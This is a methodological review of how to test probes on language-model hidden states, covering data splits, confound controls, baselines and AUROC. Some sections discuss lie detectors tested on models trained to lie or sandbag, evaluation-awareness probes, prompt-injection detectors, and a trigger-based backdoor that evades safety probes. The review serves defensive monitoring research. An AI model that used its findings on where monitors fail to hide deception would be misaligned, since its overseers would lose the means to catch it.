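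Training and test sets can share entities without sharing any text, which makes this overlap easier to overlook. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) studies hallucination with several questions about each scientist, so a random 80/20 split puts the same people in both sets. It recommends grouping folds by person. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* holds out one of eight types of social scenario at a time. It also runs the Chinese and English versions separately, so that no translation of a test scenario gets into training.

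Grouping sometimes makes almost no difference. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tests whether probes can detect errors inserted into worked solutions. Keeping all variants of a problem in one fold changed the AUROC by at most 0.003 in any of five models. This rules out the possibility that the probes succeed by memorising particular problems, but they could still be recognising the marks of a particular kind of error. The study therefore also trains probes on four error types and tests them on the fifth.

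The right group to hold out may be a model instead of a text. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to keep one of five words secret, with four versions for each word. Linear probes identified the word from the hidden states almost perfectly, even when the request was unrelated to it. But Bersia and Gaintseva point out that the same fine-tuned models appeared in every fold, so the probe may have distinguished the models instead of the words. Training the probe on three versions for each word and testing it on the fourth would be a stricter test.

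Grouping examples by one factor can still leave other factors shared between training and test data. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) builds sentences from 340 contexts, such as a profession in a given sentence frame, and eight pairs of demographic terms, such as "man" and "woman". All sentences from one context stay in one fold, so the probe is tested on contexts absent from its training data. The same eight pairs recur across folds, however, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the words. Holding out some of the pairs would test whether it detects the demographic group.

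### Crossing the concept with a cue

If a cue matches the label in every example, no split of the data can separate the two, so researchers need new examples. A crossed design includes every combination of concept and cue, so that neither predicts the other.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, applied this to probes that distinguish tests from ordinary use. Such probes usually train on benchmark questions against chat messages, so "evaluation" nearly always comes with a rigid layout. Devbunova built four sets of prompts:

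- benchmark questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K (evaluation, benchmark format)
- opening lines from MuTual, a test of dialogue reasoning (evaluation, casual format)
- first messages from ShareGPT, a collection of real chatbot conversations (deployment, casual format)
- ShareGPT messages that another model had rewritten as benchmark questions (deployment, benchmark format)

The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the ShareGPT messages 113, so Devbunova resampled the messages to match, leaving 1,076 prompts in each of these two sets. The probes were logistic regressions on the last token's hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe trained only on benchmark questions and unmodified ShareGPT messages, while the paired probe trained on all four sets. At layer 24, they called these percentages of prompts "evaluation":

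| Probe | Benchmark questions | MuTual lines | ShareGPT messages | ShareGPT rewritten as benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| Paired | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The standard probe was wrong almost every time on the two held-out sets. Rewriting the messages in a formal academic tone, without the benchmark layout, had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout, not style. Results were nearly the same at the other layers.

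For the paired probe, the source of a prompt still predicts its label perfectly, because both deployment sets come from ShareGPT and neither evaluation set does. A probe that detected the topics ShareGPT users ask about would get the same results, so the paired probe's apparent success does not establish Devbunova's conclusion that it learned the underlying concept. The random 80/20 split makes such results easier to get, because a message can be in the training set while its rewritten version, with the same label, is in the test set.

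Another of Devbunova's experiments supports this suspicion. AdvBench and HarmBench are safety benchmarks, but neither probe classified any of their prompts as "evaluation". Whatever the paired probe learned applies to MMLU and MuTual but not to these two benchmarks. A better test would draw each of the four sets from several sources and hold out whole sources.

The labels are also debatable because they record where a prompt came from, which may not be clear from the text. A chat message rewritten as a four-option question looks like a test, while a single line of MuTual dialogue doesn't. If the model classifies prompts by appearance, the standard probe may have decoded that classification correctly in both cases.

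In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) studied what a request requires of an AI agent: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether it changes something in the world. The three yes/no answers give eight classes. For each of 210 scenarios, they had a model write one request in every class and kept all eight in the same split, so a scenario's topic cannot reveal the class. However, half of the training data came from existing benchmarks, where some classes were still associated with particular sources.

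### Regressing out a cue

Researchers can try to subtract the cue from the hidden states instead of collecting new examples. They fit a linear regression that predicts each coordinate from the cue, then fit the probe on the residual, which is the part that the regression does not predict.

The regression should be fitted only on the training data. *Family lexicon*, a brain-imaging study that controls for the length of names, fits it on each training set and then applies it to the matching test set. Fitting it on all the data can bias the result. If a class's residuals must sum to zero over the whole dataset, and they average slightly above zero in the training set, they must average below zero in the test set, which pushes the probe's accuracy below chance.

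Regression works well when the cue and the concept vary separately. In the earlier example, the hidden state is c·u + 3q·v, where c is the concept and q is the cue. If c and q are independent, regressing on q removes 3q·v and leaves c·u, which a probe reads perfectly. If they always agree, the regression attributes all of u + 3v to the cue and leaves a residual of zero, so it removes the concept too.

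In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, probes sorted three kinds of reasoning with 100% accuracy, but the problems for each kind came from a different dataset. Deduction problems came from LogiQA 2.0, induction problems from ARC-Challenge and abduction problems (choosing the best explanation) from αNLI. The study ran 250 problems of each kind through Qwen3-14B and took the hidden states at layer 32. It then regressed these states on the source dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response. On the residuals, the probes' accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. The paper concludes that format explains the entire separation.

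The drop follows almost by construction, because the source dataset and the label are the same variable. Ordinary least squares with an indicator for each dataset makes the residuals add up to zero within each dataset, whatever other features it includes. Here each dataset is a class, so the residuals also add up to zero within each class. Take a yes/no label for simplicity, let p be the share of positive examples, and let rᵢ be the residual of example i. At w = 0, the gradient of a logistic probe's loss is

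−(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − p) rᵢ = −(1/n) [ (1 − p) Σ₊ rᵢ − p Σ₋ rᵢ ] = 0

where Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the sums over the positive and negative examples. As in the XOR example, w = 0 is therefore the best fit, and the probe gives every example the same score. The same holds for three classes. The study used ridge regression, which adds an L2 penalty and leaves a small part of each class average behind, so the argument is not quite exact.

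The method would give this result for any label. If the three datasets were in English, French and German, regressing out the source would also bring a language probe down to chance, even if the model represents languages. According to the paper's limitations section, the regression may have removed genuine signal. The paper leaves a run without the source variable to future work.

The other checks do not fill the gap. A classifier that saw only the number of options was 33.3% accurate, which is chance for three datasets, yet the paper takes this as confirmation that the number of options is an easy cue. Only αNLI has two options, so a well-fitted classifier would get all of its problems and half of the others right, for an accuracy of 66.7%. When the study kept only the two datasets with four options, the probe still separated them almost perfectly, so the number of options cannot explain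 that result.

In the study, a probe for the source dataset was also 100% accurate, so a probe's success on these data could reflect either the kind of reasoning or the dataset. That is a good reason to reject the original inference, but it doesn't show that the model lacks separate representations. Testing for them would require different kinds of reasoning within one dataset, as the paper recommends.

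Researchers can also correct for a cue by counterbalancing, which means dropping or repeating examples until the cue no longer predicts the label. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* compares this with regression. After each correction, it tests whether the brain data still predict the confounding variable and whether that variable still predicts the label. Counterbalancing would have been impossible with the reasoning datasets, because ARC had no deductive problems to repeat. Trying it would have revealed the flaw, which was easy to miss with regression because the result was a plausible number.

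### Holding out a whole mathematical structure

A probe can also pass a severe test. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, studied whether language models represent which mathematical objects belong to which structures. The study used 2,604 statements of the form "x is a c" or "x is not a c", covering 18 objects in six phrasings. For example, "S₃ is an abelian group" is a near miss, meaning that the object belongs to a broader structure but not to the one named. S₃, the group of ways to reorder three things, is not abelian because the result of two reorderings depends on their order.

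For each structure, Gangloff trained a linear probe for truth on statements about all the other structures and tested it on statements about the one held out. The AUROC on only near misses and statements about genuine members was about 0.85 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.98 for a 32-billion-parameter one. Holding out one object at a time gave almost the same results. A probe on word counts scored 0.58 with an object held out and 0.20 with a structure held out.

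The word-count probe is a weak baseline because a linear probe on word counts cannot represent which objects go with which structures. The stronger argument is that a probe trained without any statements about abelian groups cannot have memorised which objects are abelian, so it has to get this information from the hidden states.

There is a loophole, because some objects belong to many structures and others to few. A probe could guess that ℤ, the integers, belongs to a new structure because it belonged to most of the others. Gangloff closed this loophole in two ways:

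- Among statements about a single object, where guesses about the object cannot help, the probe's AUROC was still 0.90 to 0.91 on the smaller model and 0.98 on the larger.
- A probe on states averaged over all the structures, which keep only the object and the phrasing, scored 0.41 to 0.43.
A separate test checked that the probe does not go by the structure alone. It compared statements about two objects and the same structure, such as ℤ and S₃ for "abelian group". The probe gave the true statement the higher probability in 66 or 68 of 72 cases on the smaller model, depending on the layer, and in all 72 on the larger.

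Training and testing still used the same six templates, so the result shows transfer to new structures but not to new templates.

### Baselines that never see the hidden state

A classifier trained on word counts is one example of a text-only baseline, which gets the same training and test examples as the probe but no hidden states. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) traces the approach to research on natural language inference, where a system must decide whether a second sentence follows from the first. Classifiers given only the second sentence did much better than chance, which showed that those sentences contained clues to the answers.

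A word-statistics baseline can even outperform the model's own representation. Gangloff also built a vector for each mathematical concept by taking the model's average state on texts about that concept and subtracting the average over all concepts. These vectors separated texts about a concept from other texts with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.79, while word statistics from the same texts reached 0.98. The vectors may contain information beyond vocabulary, but this separation isn't evidence that they do.

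*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) scores each probe by its margin over the strongest of four baselines on the same folds. The probes use the hidden state just before a model answers a factual question to predict whether the answer will be correct. Earlier question sets mostly mixed easy old facts with events after the model's training cutoff, so a probe could succeed by detecting recent dates. Kazei added obscure older facts, which the model should often get wrong, and covered four subjects in each of the three categories. The baselines used increasing amounts of information: the words of the question, measured features such as its length, its subject, and finally its category.

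On Qwen3-1.7B, the margin for correctness was only 2.4 percentage points over all questions and −2.5 points among the obscure ones, within the variation between folds. The margin for distinguishing refusals from confident wrong answers was larger on Qwen3-1.7B (7.4 points) and Gemma 2 2B (16.3 points), but only 2.2 points on Llama 3.2 3B. Small margins are slightly inflated because Kazei took the best of 29 layers for the probe but the best of only four baselines.

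Llama's probe did much better on correctness in two other question sets, with margins of 21 to 25 points. It also kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the most common answer when transferred between datasets without refitting, while the other two models' probes collapsed. Text-only baselines therefore don't always explain a probe's success, and whether they do can differ between models of similar size.

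A probe may also recover only information that is already available from the model's output. In *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) fitted probes to predict a model's loss on each token, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. The obvious baseline is the model's confidence, the highest probability it gives to any next token. Carmichael ranked the examples by probe score, loss, confidence and the length of the hidden-state vector, then regressed the probe-score and loss rankings on the other two and correlated the residuals.

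For GPT-2, the correlation between the probe's score and the loss fell from 0.549 to 0.282. Controlling for the spread of the whole output distribution lowered it further, to 0.196. On average across 13 models, confidence and state length accounted for 57.7% of the original correlation. These results are consistent with the loss being decodable, but only the remaining correlation supports using the probe to monitor for errors that the output doesn't reveal.

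### New datasets and misleading prompts

In leave-one-dataset-out testing, researchers train on all datasets but one, test on that one, and repeat this for each dataset. *Latent Undertow* (2026) did this with 29 datasets and probes for the intent behind a prompt, on layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Only seven of the datasets contained both classes, and in the other 22, recognising the dataset was enough to know the label. The best probe's AUROC was 0.998 on ordinary test data, but averaged 0.918 when the seven datasets with both classes were held out. The share of pairs (one prompt from each class) that the probe ranked in the wrong order therefore rose from 0.2% to an average of 8.2%.

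*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), which introduced this protocol for detectors of malicious prompts, also looks for the cues responsible. It breaks each hidden state into features that ideally each stand for one concept, and fits a linear classifier on them. It then compares each feature's weight with its weight when a dataset is left out of training. If the weight vanishes or changes sign, the feature's usefulness depended on that dataset. The layout of emails, for instance, can identify prompts from the Enron email collection. A feature with a stable weight may still be a cue, if all the datasets share it.

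Holding out datasets is a weak test if the new ones resemble the old. Choo and colleagues took 200 of their 920 test requests from benchmarks not used in training. But for requests that need only calculation, they trained on GSM8K and tested on MATH, which are both collections of mathematics problems. A probe that recognised mathematics problems would do well on both.

A harder test reverses the correlation between the cue and the label. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) describes three test sets: the original, a balanced set where the cue is unrelated to the label, and an inverted set where 95% of the images have combinations of cue and label that were rare in training. A classifier that ignores the cue should do equally well on all three.

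Choo and colleagues wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. One asks how many cables a report titled "Current Stock" lists, and gives the number in the question itself. The title suggests a need for live inventory data, but the request needs no outside information. These are the percentages of requests for which a method got all three properties right, where random guessing would give 12.5%:

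| Method | Main test set | Misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0 | 60.5 |
| Words and word pairs | 83.3 | 38.6 |
| Words and character sequences | 86.0 | 35.9 |
| Sentence embeddings from another model | 84.1 | 37.3 |

The probe scores almost perfectly on the main test set, but a classifier with no access to Llama is only eight points behind. On the misleading requests the gap widens to about 22 points, so the probe picks up information that the baselines miss. The probe also loses a third of its accuracy on these requests, which suggests that it relied partly on wording cues. The requests may be harder in other ways too, so those cues may not explain the whole drop.

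### The instruction around a statement

Templates can differ in the instructions around a statement as well as in its wording, and these instructions can change the hidden state that a probe reads. Poulis and colleagues compared plain statements with the same statements placed between the question "Is the following correct?" and the word "Answer:". They fitted a truth probe for each template and layer.

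For simple factual statements, the probe directions for the two templates were almost perpendicular. But probes for different instructions pointed in similar directions. The plain template ends in a full stop and the other in a colon, so the probes read different tokens. Replacing the colon with a full stop still gave consistent results in the layers where truth was decodable.

Probes with perpendicular directions can still transfer. If the concept c contributes c·(u + v) to the hidden state, with u and v perpendicular, probes along u and along v both read it perfectly. Applying the plain-statement probes to the other template tests transfer more directly. In that test, AUROC dropped sharply at some layers for simple statements and their negations, and stayed well below its original level for statements that require counting. It fell less for arithmetic probes.

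The instruction also improved transfer between topics. At layer 25, a probe fitted on plain one-step equations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on factual statements. When both kinds of statement came with an instruction, this rose to 1.0. Probes fitted on two-step equations transferred weakly without an instruction and reached 0.96 with one. Anyone claiming that a truth direction is general should therefore specify the template as well as the topics.

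Even an invisible part of the template can affect a probe's results. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* reports a probe on Mistral-7B with an AUROC of 0.534, about chance. The software had inserted the start-of-text token twice, and correcting this changed both the AUROC and the choice of layer.

### From prompted lies to trained ones

Researchers train most deception probes on models that were prompted to lie, but want to use them on models that lie without such a prompt, perhaps because of something they learned in training. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested whether lie detectors still work when moved from the first kind of model to the second.

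For prompted lying, they used about 5,000 answers to trivia questions, with 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying. They tuned the detectors on separate questions with separate prompts. For trained lying, they built 13 model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw. One kind believes that the user is female and acts on this, for instance when choosing word endings in French, but denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately does badly on mathematics questions in English.

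They tested three detectors that do not read the model's written reasoning. The Apollo probe trains on hidden states from true and false facts under honest and deceptive prompts. The Did-You-Lie probe asks the model whether it lied and reads the hidden state at its yes or no. The third detector is not a probe of hidden states: it asks 50 unrelated questions and uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers, and AUROC:

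| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Cooney and colleagues refitted every detector on each model organism, so the drop does not come from changes to the model after the probe was fitted. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was close to chance, but its AUROC was 0.75, so its scores still partly separated the two classes. The threshold, set to flag 1% of ordinary answers, did not suit the new data.

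The test sets differed in both how the lying was produced and what the lies were about. To separate these effects, Cooney and colleagues prompted the original models with the instructions behind the gender organisms instead of training them. The Apollo and unrelated-questions detectors did badly on these prompted lies, so the new kind of lie was enough to make them fail without any training. The Did-You-Lie probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted lies, so its drop on the trained models probably comes from the training.

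If a model has come to believe its false statements, it is not lying, and a detector is right to classify it as honest. Cooney and colleagues found little evidence that most earlier model organisms held the beliefs they were supposed to hide. They therefore discarded answers where the written reasoning did not show the hidden belief, and checked some of the models on new tasks. On 94% of new mathematics questions, the mathematics organisms reasoned about underperforming. Selecting answers by their written reasoning favoured a fourth detector, another language model that reads this reasoning. Its balanced accuracy on the trained models was 0.82.

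## Comparing readers and splits together

Of the three lie detectors in the UK AI Security Institute's study, the one that uses unrelated questions had the highest AUROC on prompted lies and the lowest on trained ones. So a ranking of readers can reverse when the test data change. Whether a concept seems to transfer can also depend on which reader researchers fit. To see both effects, they can fit several readers on the same examples, test each one on several splits, and put the results in a table with readers as rows and splits as columns.

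### Building the table

1. Set aside a test set for each column before fitting anything, keeping whole templates or datasets out of the training data where the column requires it.
2. Fit every reader on the same training set. All the cells in a row then describe one fitted reader, and the columns differ only in their test examples.
3. Divide the training set into folds by template, and use these folds to choose each reader's layer, penalty and other settings. Try equally many settings for each reader.
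4. Refit each reader on the whole training set with its chosen settings. Use several random seeds for readers such as MLPs, whose results depend on their starting weights.
5. Score every reader once on every test set and change nothing afterwards.
6. To compare two readers, repeatedly resample whole groups of related test examples and compute the difference between the two AUROCs each time.

Choosing a probe's layer by its test scores can hide much of its failure to transfer. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes to tell correct from incorrect medical answers in textbook prose, then tested the probes on answers rewritten in the style of patients, clinical notes and casual posts. The average AUROC was 0.095 lower on the other styles than on textbook prose when they picked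 the best layer for each style from its test scores, and 0.160 lower when they picked the layer from textbook answers alone.

The table should also include a baseline that involves no probe. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to predict how reliable a model's answers are. Their measure is 1 for a perfect ordering of the answers by reliability and 0 for a random one. On short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, an MLP probe on middle-layer states scored 0.63 after training on similar data, but 0.32 after training on one dataset from a different task. The probability Llama assigned to its own answer scored 0.57 and required no training.

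A low score in a column may just mean that its examples are harder. Fitting the readers on other examples from the same source helps check this. Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes still did well when trained and tested on the same kind of data. The information was therefore still available where transfer had failed, but its relation to the hidden state had changed.

### An invented example

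Suppose researchers test whether a model represents the truth of simple statements. In their training templates, true statements are always longer than false ones. They test three readers on new statements in the same templates, new templates where length is unrelated to truth, and new templates where false statements are always longer.

Let each reader's score be a·c + b·q + e. Here c is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, q is 1 for a long statement and −1 for a short one, and e is normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. If Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, the AUROCs are:

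- Φ(√2(a + b)) when true statements are longer
- ¼Φ(√2(a + b)) + ½Φ(√2a) + ¼Φ(√2(a − b)) when length is unrelated to truth
- Φ(√2(a − b)) when false statements are longer

The middle formula has three terms because the true statement is the longer one in a quarter of the pairs and the shorter one in another quarter. In the remaining half, both have the same length. With invented values of a and b, the table looks like this:

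| Reader | a | b | New items | New templates | New templates, cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Logistic regression | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| MLP | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.20 |

The MLP is the best reader on new items and the worst on new templates. Logistic regression responds to truth as strongly as the difference of means does, but it scores 0.50 in the last column because its responses to truth and length cancel out. It could easily rely on length more than the difference of means does, since it gives extra weight to directions in which the states vary little within each class. An MLP can also use traces of length that no linear reader can find.

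With real readers, a and b are unknown, but the first and last columns provide an estimate. If z₁ and z₃ are the values at which Φ equals the AUROCs in those columns, then a = (z₁ + z₃)/(2√2) and b = (z₁ − z₃)/(2√2). If these estimates of a and b don't reproduce the middle column, the new templates probably changed something besides length, or the scores are not normally distributed.

### Four patterns

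All the cells in the table measure prediction, so no pattern among them is evidence that the model uses the concept. The patterns differ in how strongly they support claims about decodability and transfer.

If every reader succeeds in every column, even a weak reader such as a difference of means can decode the label, and the result transfers across all the changes tested. The probe is unlikely to have computed the label itself, because a difference of means can compute so little. But all the test sets may share a cue, and only a column that reverses the cue would reveal this. An untrained network might give the same results, so researchers should run the same tests on one.

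In the invented example, stronger readers score higher than weaker ones on new items but lower on new templates. Their success on new items supports decodability within the training templates. The difference of means' score of 0.80 also supports some transfer, even when length points to the wrong answer. The obvious explanation for the reversed ranking is that the stronger readers relied more on length, but an MLP with poorly chosen settings could also do worse on new templates. Adding training templates where length doesn't predict truth would help distinguish these explanations. An MLP that had relied on length should then improve on new templates, while a badly tuned one would probably still do worse than the weaker readers.

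If only strong readers such as MLPs succeed, and they succeed on every test set, the result supports decodability and transfer for those readers but not for linear ones. The rival explanation is that the MLP computes the label from simpler information. That computation will also transfer if the information is available in every test set. The weaker readers may also have failed because they were poorly fitted or were given fewer tokens.

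If every reader fails in every column, the table neither supports nor refutes any of the four claims. The readers may have been given the wrong layer or token, too few examples, or faulty labels.

### When the label itself favours a nonlinear reader

A real table comes close to the case where only strong readers succeed. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, took models' answers to trivia questions and added the word "True" or "False" after each one. The label was whether that word described the answer correctly. They trained readers on one dataset, TriviaQA, chose the layers on separate TriviaQA questions, and tested on two other datasets. One of the readers, linear discriminant analysis (LDA), corrects the difference of means for how the coordinates vary together. These are the AUROCs, with a dash where a reader was not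 significantly better than chance:

| Reader | Gemma, HaluEval | Gemma, PopQA | Llama, HaluEval | Llama, PopQA | Qwen, HaluEval | Qwen, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.616 | – | 0.597 | 0.589 | 0.671 | 0.672 |
| Logistic regression | 0.667 | – | 0.633 | 0.649 | 0.612 | 0.591 |
| LDA | 0.703 | 0.558 | 0.630 | 0.661 | 0.643 | 0.595 |
| MLP | 0.745 | 0.653 | 0.710 | 0.678 | 0.678 | 0.573 |

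The MLP leads in five of the six columns. There were at least 280 training examples per coordinate, so this lead is unlikely to arise just because LDA estimated the correlations between coordinates badly, as it can with few examples. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that a single linear direction misses part of the signal for correctness.

Their label makes this conclusion doubtful. It is positive for a correct answer followed by "True" and for a wrong answer followed by "False", which is an XOR pattern. The MLP may therefore have computed the label from two separately stored pieces of information, the answer's correctness and the added word, which a linear reader cannot do. A simple check is to fit one linear reader on states from inputs ending in "True" and another on states from inputs ending in "False". Within each group, the label depends only on whether the answer is correct. If these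 two readers did as well as the MLP, the MLP's advantage over a single linear reader would come from combining the two pieces of information.

### Four comparisons of capacity

#### Prompt injection

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that an AI agent will read, such as an email or web page. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained probes to detect whether the latest content an agent had received contained such an attack. They trained the probes on eight combinations of task environment, system prompt and attack. The strict test used 16 other combinations in which all three were new.

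Linear probes had an average AUROC of 0.964 over four layers, compared with 0.897 for MLPs with residual connections. The best plain MLP scored 0.947, just below the worst linear probe at 0.948. However, Dong and colleagues tried different learning rates and batch sizes only for the linear probes. These settings alone moved the linear average over three layers between 0.919 and 0.970, so the MLPs may have scored lower because they were poorly tuned. The architecture comparison also includes only strict-test scores, so readers cannot tell whether the MLPs overfitted the training attacks or learned them badly.

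The strict test is also easier than it sounds. One training attack is the text of a held-out attack with extra sentences in front, and another held-out attack is that same text with tool calls inserted. In half of the 16 combinations, much of the attack wording was therefore already in the probes' training data. A linear probe also reached 0.965 on two other benchmarks, so this overlap probably doesn't explain all of its success.

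#### Twenty-nine datasets

*Latent Undertow* tested probes for malicious prompts by holding out each of 29 datasets in turn, and it compared five readers. The table gives each reader's average AUROC on the seven datasets that contain both malicious and harmless prompts. It also gives results for InjecAgent, which contains only attacks on agents that use tools, and xLAM, which contains only harmless requests to use tools. MultiMax is a nonlinear reader with ten heads, and it takes each head's highest score over all the tokens.

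| Reader | Tokens read | Average AUROC | InjecAgent attacks flagged (%) | xLAM requests passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 0.814 | 100.0 | 7.3 |
| Linear on averaged states | 16 | 0.863 | 90.2 | 22.2 |
| MLP | All | 0.844 | 35.8 | 0.2 |
| Attention | All | 0.918 | 56.1 | 99.5 |
| MultiMax | All | 0.879 | 6.6 | 99.9 |

The stronger readers do better on average, but on InjecAgent the linear probe caught every attack and MultiMax caught almost none. The linear probe also flagged nearly all the harmless requests in xLAM, so it may have classified prompts about tools as malicious. Its InjecAgent result therefore doesn't show that it was better at recognising tool attacks.

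The averages also don't isolate the effect of capacity, because the readers use different numbers of tokens. A linear reader of 16 averaged states did better than an MLP that used every token. The linear probe's AUROC also varied widely with the choice of held-out dataset, with a standard deviation of 0.164 across the seven datasets.

#### Medical writing styles

Mishra and colleagues compared the difference of means with logistic regression on their medical answers. Logistic regression was slightly ahead on textbook prose, averaging 0.776 against 0.754 over four models. On clinical notes, which consist of fragments and abbreviations, the difference of means was ahead by 0.070, perhaps because logistic regression, the stronger reader, relied on features of the training style. Capacity alone cannot explain this result, though, because an MLP, which is stronger still, also beat logistic regression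 on clinical notes, by 0.039 in a looser test that included facts from the training set.

Mishra and colleagues attribute logistic regression's worse performance than the difference of means to the L2 penalty, which they think made it fit textbook prose too closely. The penalty was more likely too weak, since a stronger one would have moved the logistic direction towards the difference of means. They used the same penalty throughout, with 800 training statements and between 2,304 and 4,096 coordinates. The MLP had a further safeguard against overfitting, because its training stopped when it no longer improved on separate examples.

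#### Bracket sequences

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets such as ([{}]). They fitted linear readers to predict depth, the number of brackets still open at each position. Depth is a number rather than a yes/no label, so they measured R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average of the test data, and negative for anything worse.

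| Test sequences | Correlation with true depth | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Like the training sequences | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Longer | 0.18 | −2.20 |
| More deeply nested | 0.38 | −1.00 |

Sharma and colleagues tried limiting the reader to 8, 16 or 32 principal components, and using four strengths of L2 penalty on the full state. R² stayed negative on both harder test sets in every case. The readers' predictions preserved some of the order of the depths, but rescaling them would not have helped much, because the best R² a linear rescaling can reach is the square of the correlation, which is only 0.03 for the longer sequences and 0.14 for the deeper ones.

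All these readers are linear, so excess capacity can't be the cause, but the experiment didn't test whether an MLP would do better. A linear reader for the type of the most recent unclosed bracket was 100% accurate on all three test sets, so changes in length and nesting don't make every linear reader fail.

### Why the comparisons disagree

This is partly because "capacity" means different things in these studies: nonlinearity, the number of tokens, the number of directions or the strength of a penalty. An MLP has a clear advantage if the label requires combining two pieces of information, as it may in the trivia experiment. If a model already represents the presence of an injected instruction along one direction, an MLP offers little benefit and has more ways to fit the training attacks.

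The amount of training data differs too. Mishra and colleagues had 800 statements, while Bhandari and colleagues had more than 600,000 examples for each model. A flexible reader should benefit from the larger set. But Dong and colleagues had tens of thousands of examples and their MLPs still did worse, so sample size doesn't fully explain the results.

Reducing capacity can harm transfer. Bhandari and colleagues limited their MLP on Gemma to the 64 strongest of the 2,304 directions in the training states. The MLP kept 95% of its advantage over chance on HaluEval, but only 56% on PopQA. PopQA asks about obscure subjects, and the directions that mattered for it were apparently weak in the training states.

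Stacey and colleagues varied the reader while keeping the training set at 1,800 examples. Most architectures performed about equally well on unfamiliar data, although linear probes could do substantially worse, depending on how they were trained. Other choices made a larger difference, including which tokens the reader used. Averaging the states over all the tokens of an answer scored 0.58 on familiar data, and using only the last token scored 0.57. When the training tasks differed from the test task, the scores fell to 0.25 and 0.09. Researchers who change the reader and the tokens together could therefore attribute to the reader an improvement that came from the tokens.

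More capacity also cannot make up for information about the new data that is missing from the training examples. *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026) replaced a linear reader of a vision model with an MLP and then with a small transformer, and both still had much larger errors on the most intense cases. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) describes an extreme possibility, in which a model misbehaves only on inputs picked out by a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. An MLP could represent this function but could not learn it from a feasible number of examples. A probe can avoid this problem if the model has already computed the function's output and stored it where the probe can read it.

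Broader training data can help more than a different reader. When Mishra and colleagues spread the same number of training statements over all four writing styles, logistic regression improved by an average of 0.079 on clinical notes, slightly more than the 0.070 gained by switching to the difference of means.

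## What an AUROC value shows

Each cell in a table of readers and splits holds an AUROC, which measures only how well one reader ordered one set of examples. The value doesn't depend on why the reader ordered them that way. Researchers often conclude from a high AUROC, such as 0.90, that a model encodes a concept, but the value alone isn't enough to show this.

### Only the order counts

AUROC is a rescaled form of the Mann–Whitney statistic, which statisticians use to test whether values in one group tend to exceed those in another. To compute it, rank all the scores from lowest to highest, give tied scores their average rank, and add up the ranks of the n₊ positive examples to get R₊. With n₋ negative examples,

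AUROC = [ R₊ − n₊(n₊ + 1)/2 ] / (n₊n₋)

The subtracted term is the smallest rank sum the positives could have. In the earlier six-statement example, the true statements have ranks 6, 4 and 2½, so the AUROC is (12.5 − 6)/9, or 0.72 as before. Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained this equivalence to radiologists in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* and stressed that it holds whatever the distribution of the scores.

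AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks statements, so it does not measure calibration, which is whether the probe's probabilities match actual frequencies. A probe that gives every true statement a 0.09 probability of being true and every false one 0.08 has an AUROC of 1. With the usual threshold of 0.5, it would call every statement false.

A small change in AUROC can also hide a large change in a probe's performance at the threshold someone wants to use. *Latent Undertow* added an average of 3.3 typing errors to each prompt and ran a linear probe for malicious prompts on them. The AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925, but at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the probe caught 85.4% of malicious prompts instead of 97.4%, so it missed more than five times as many.

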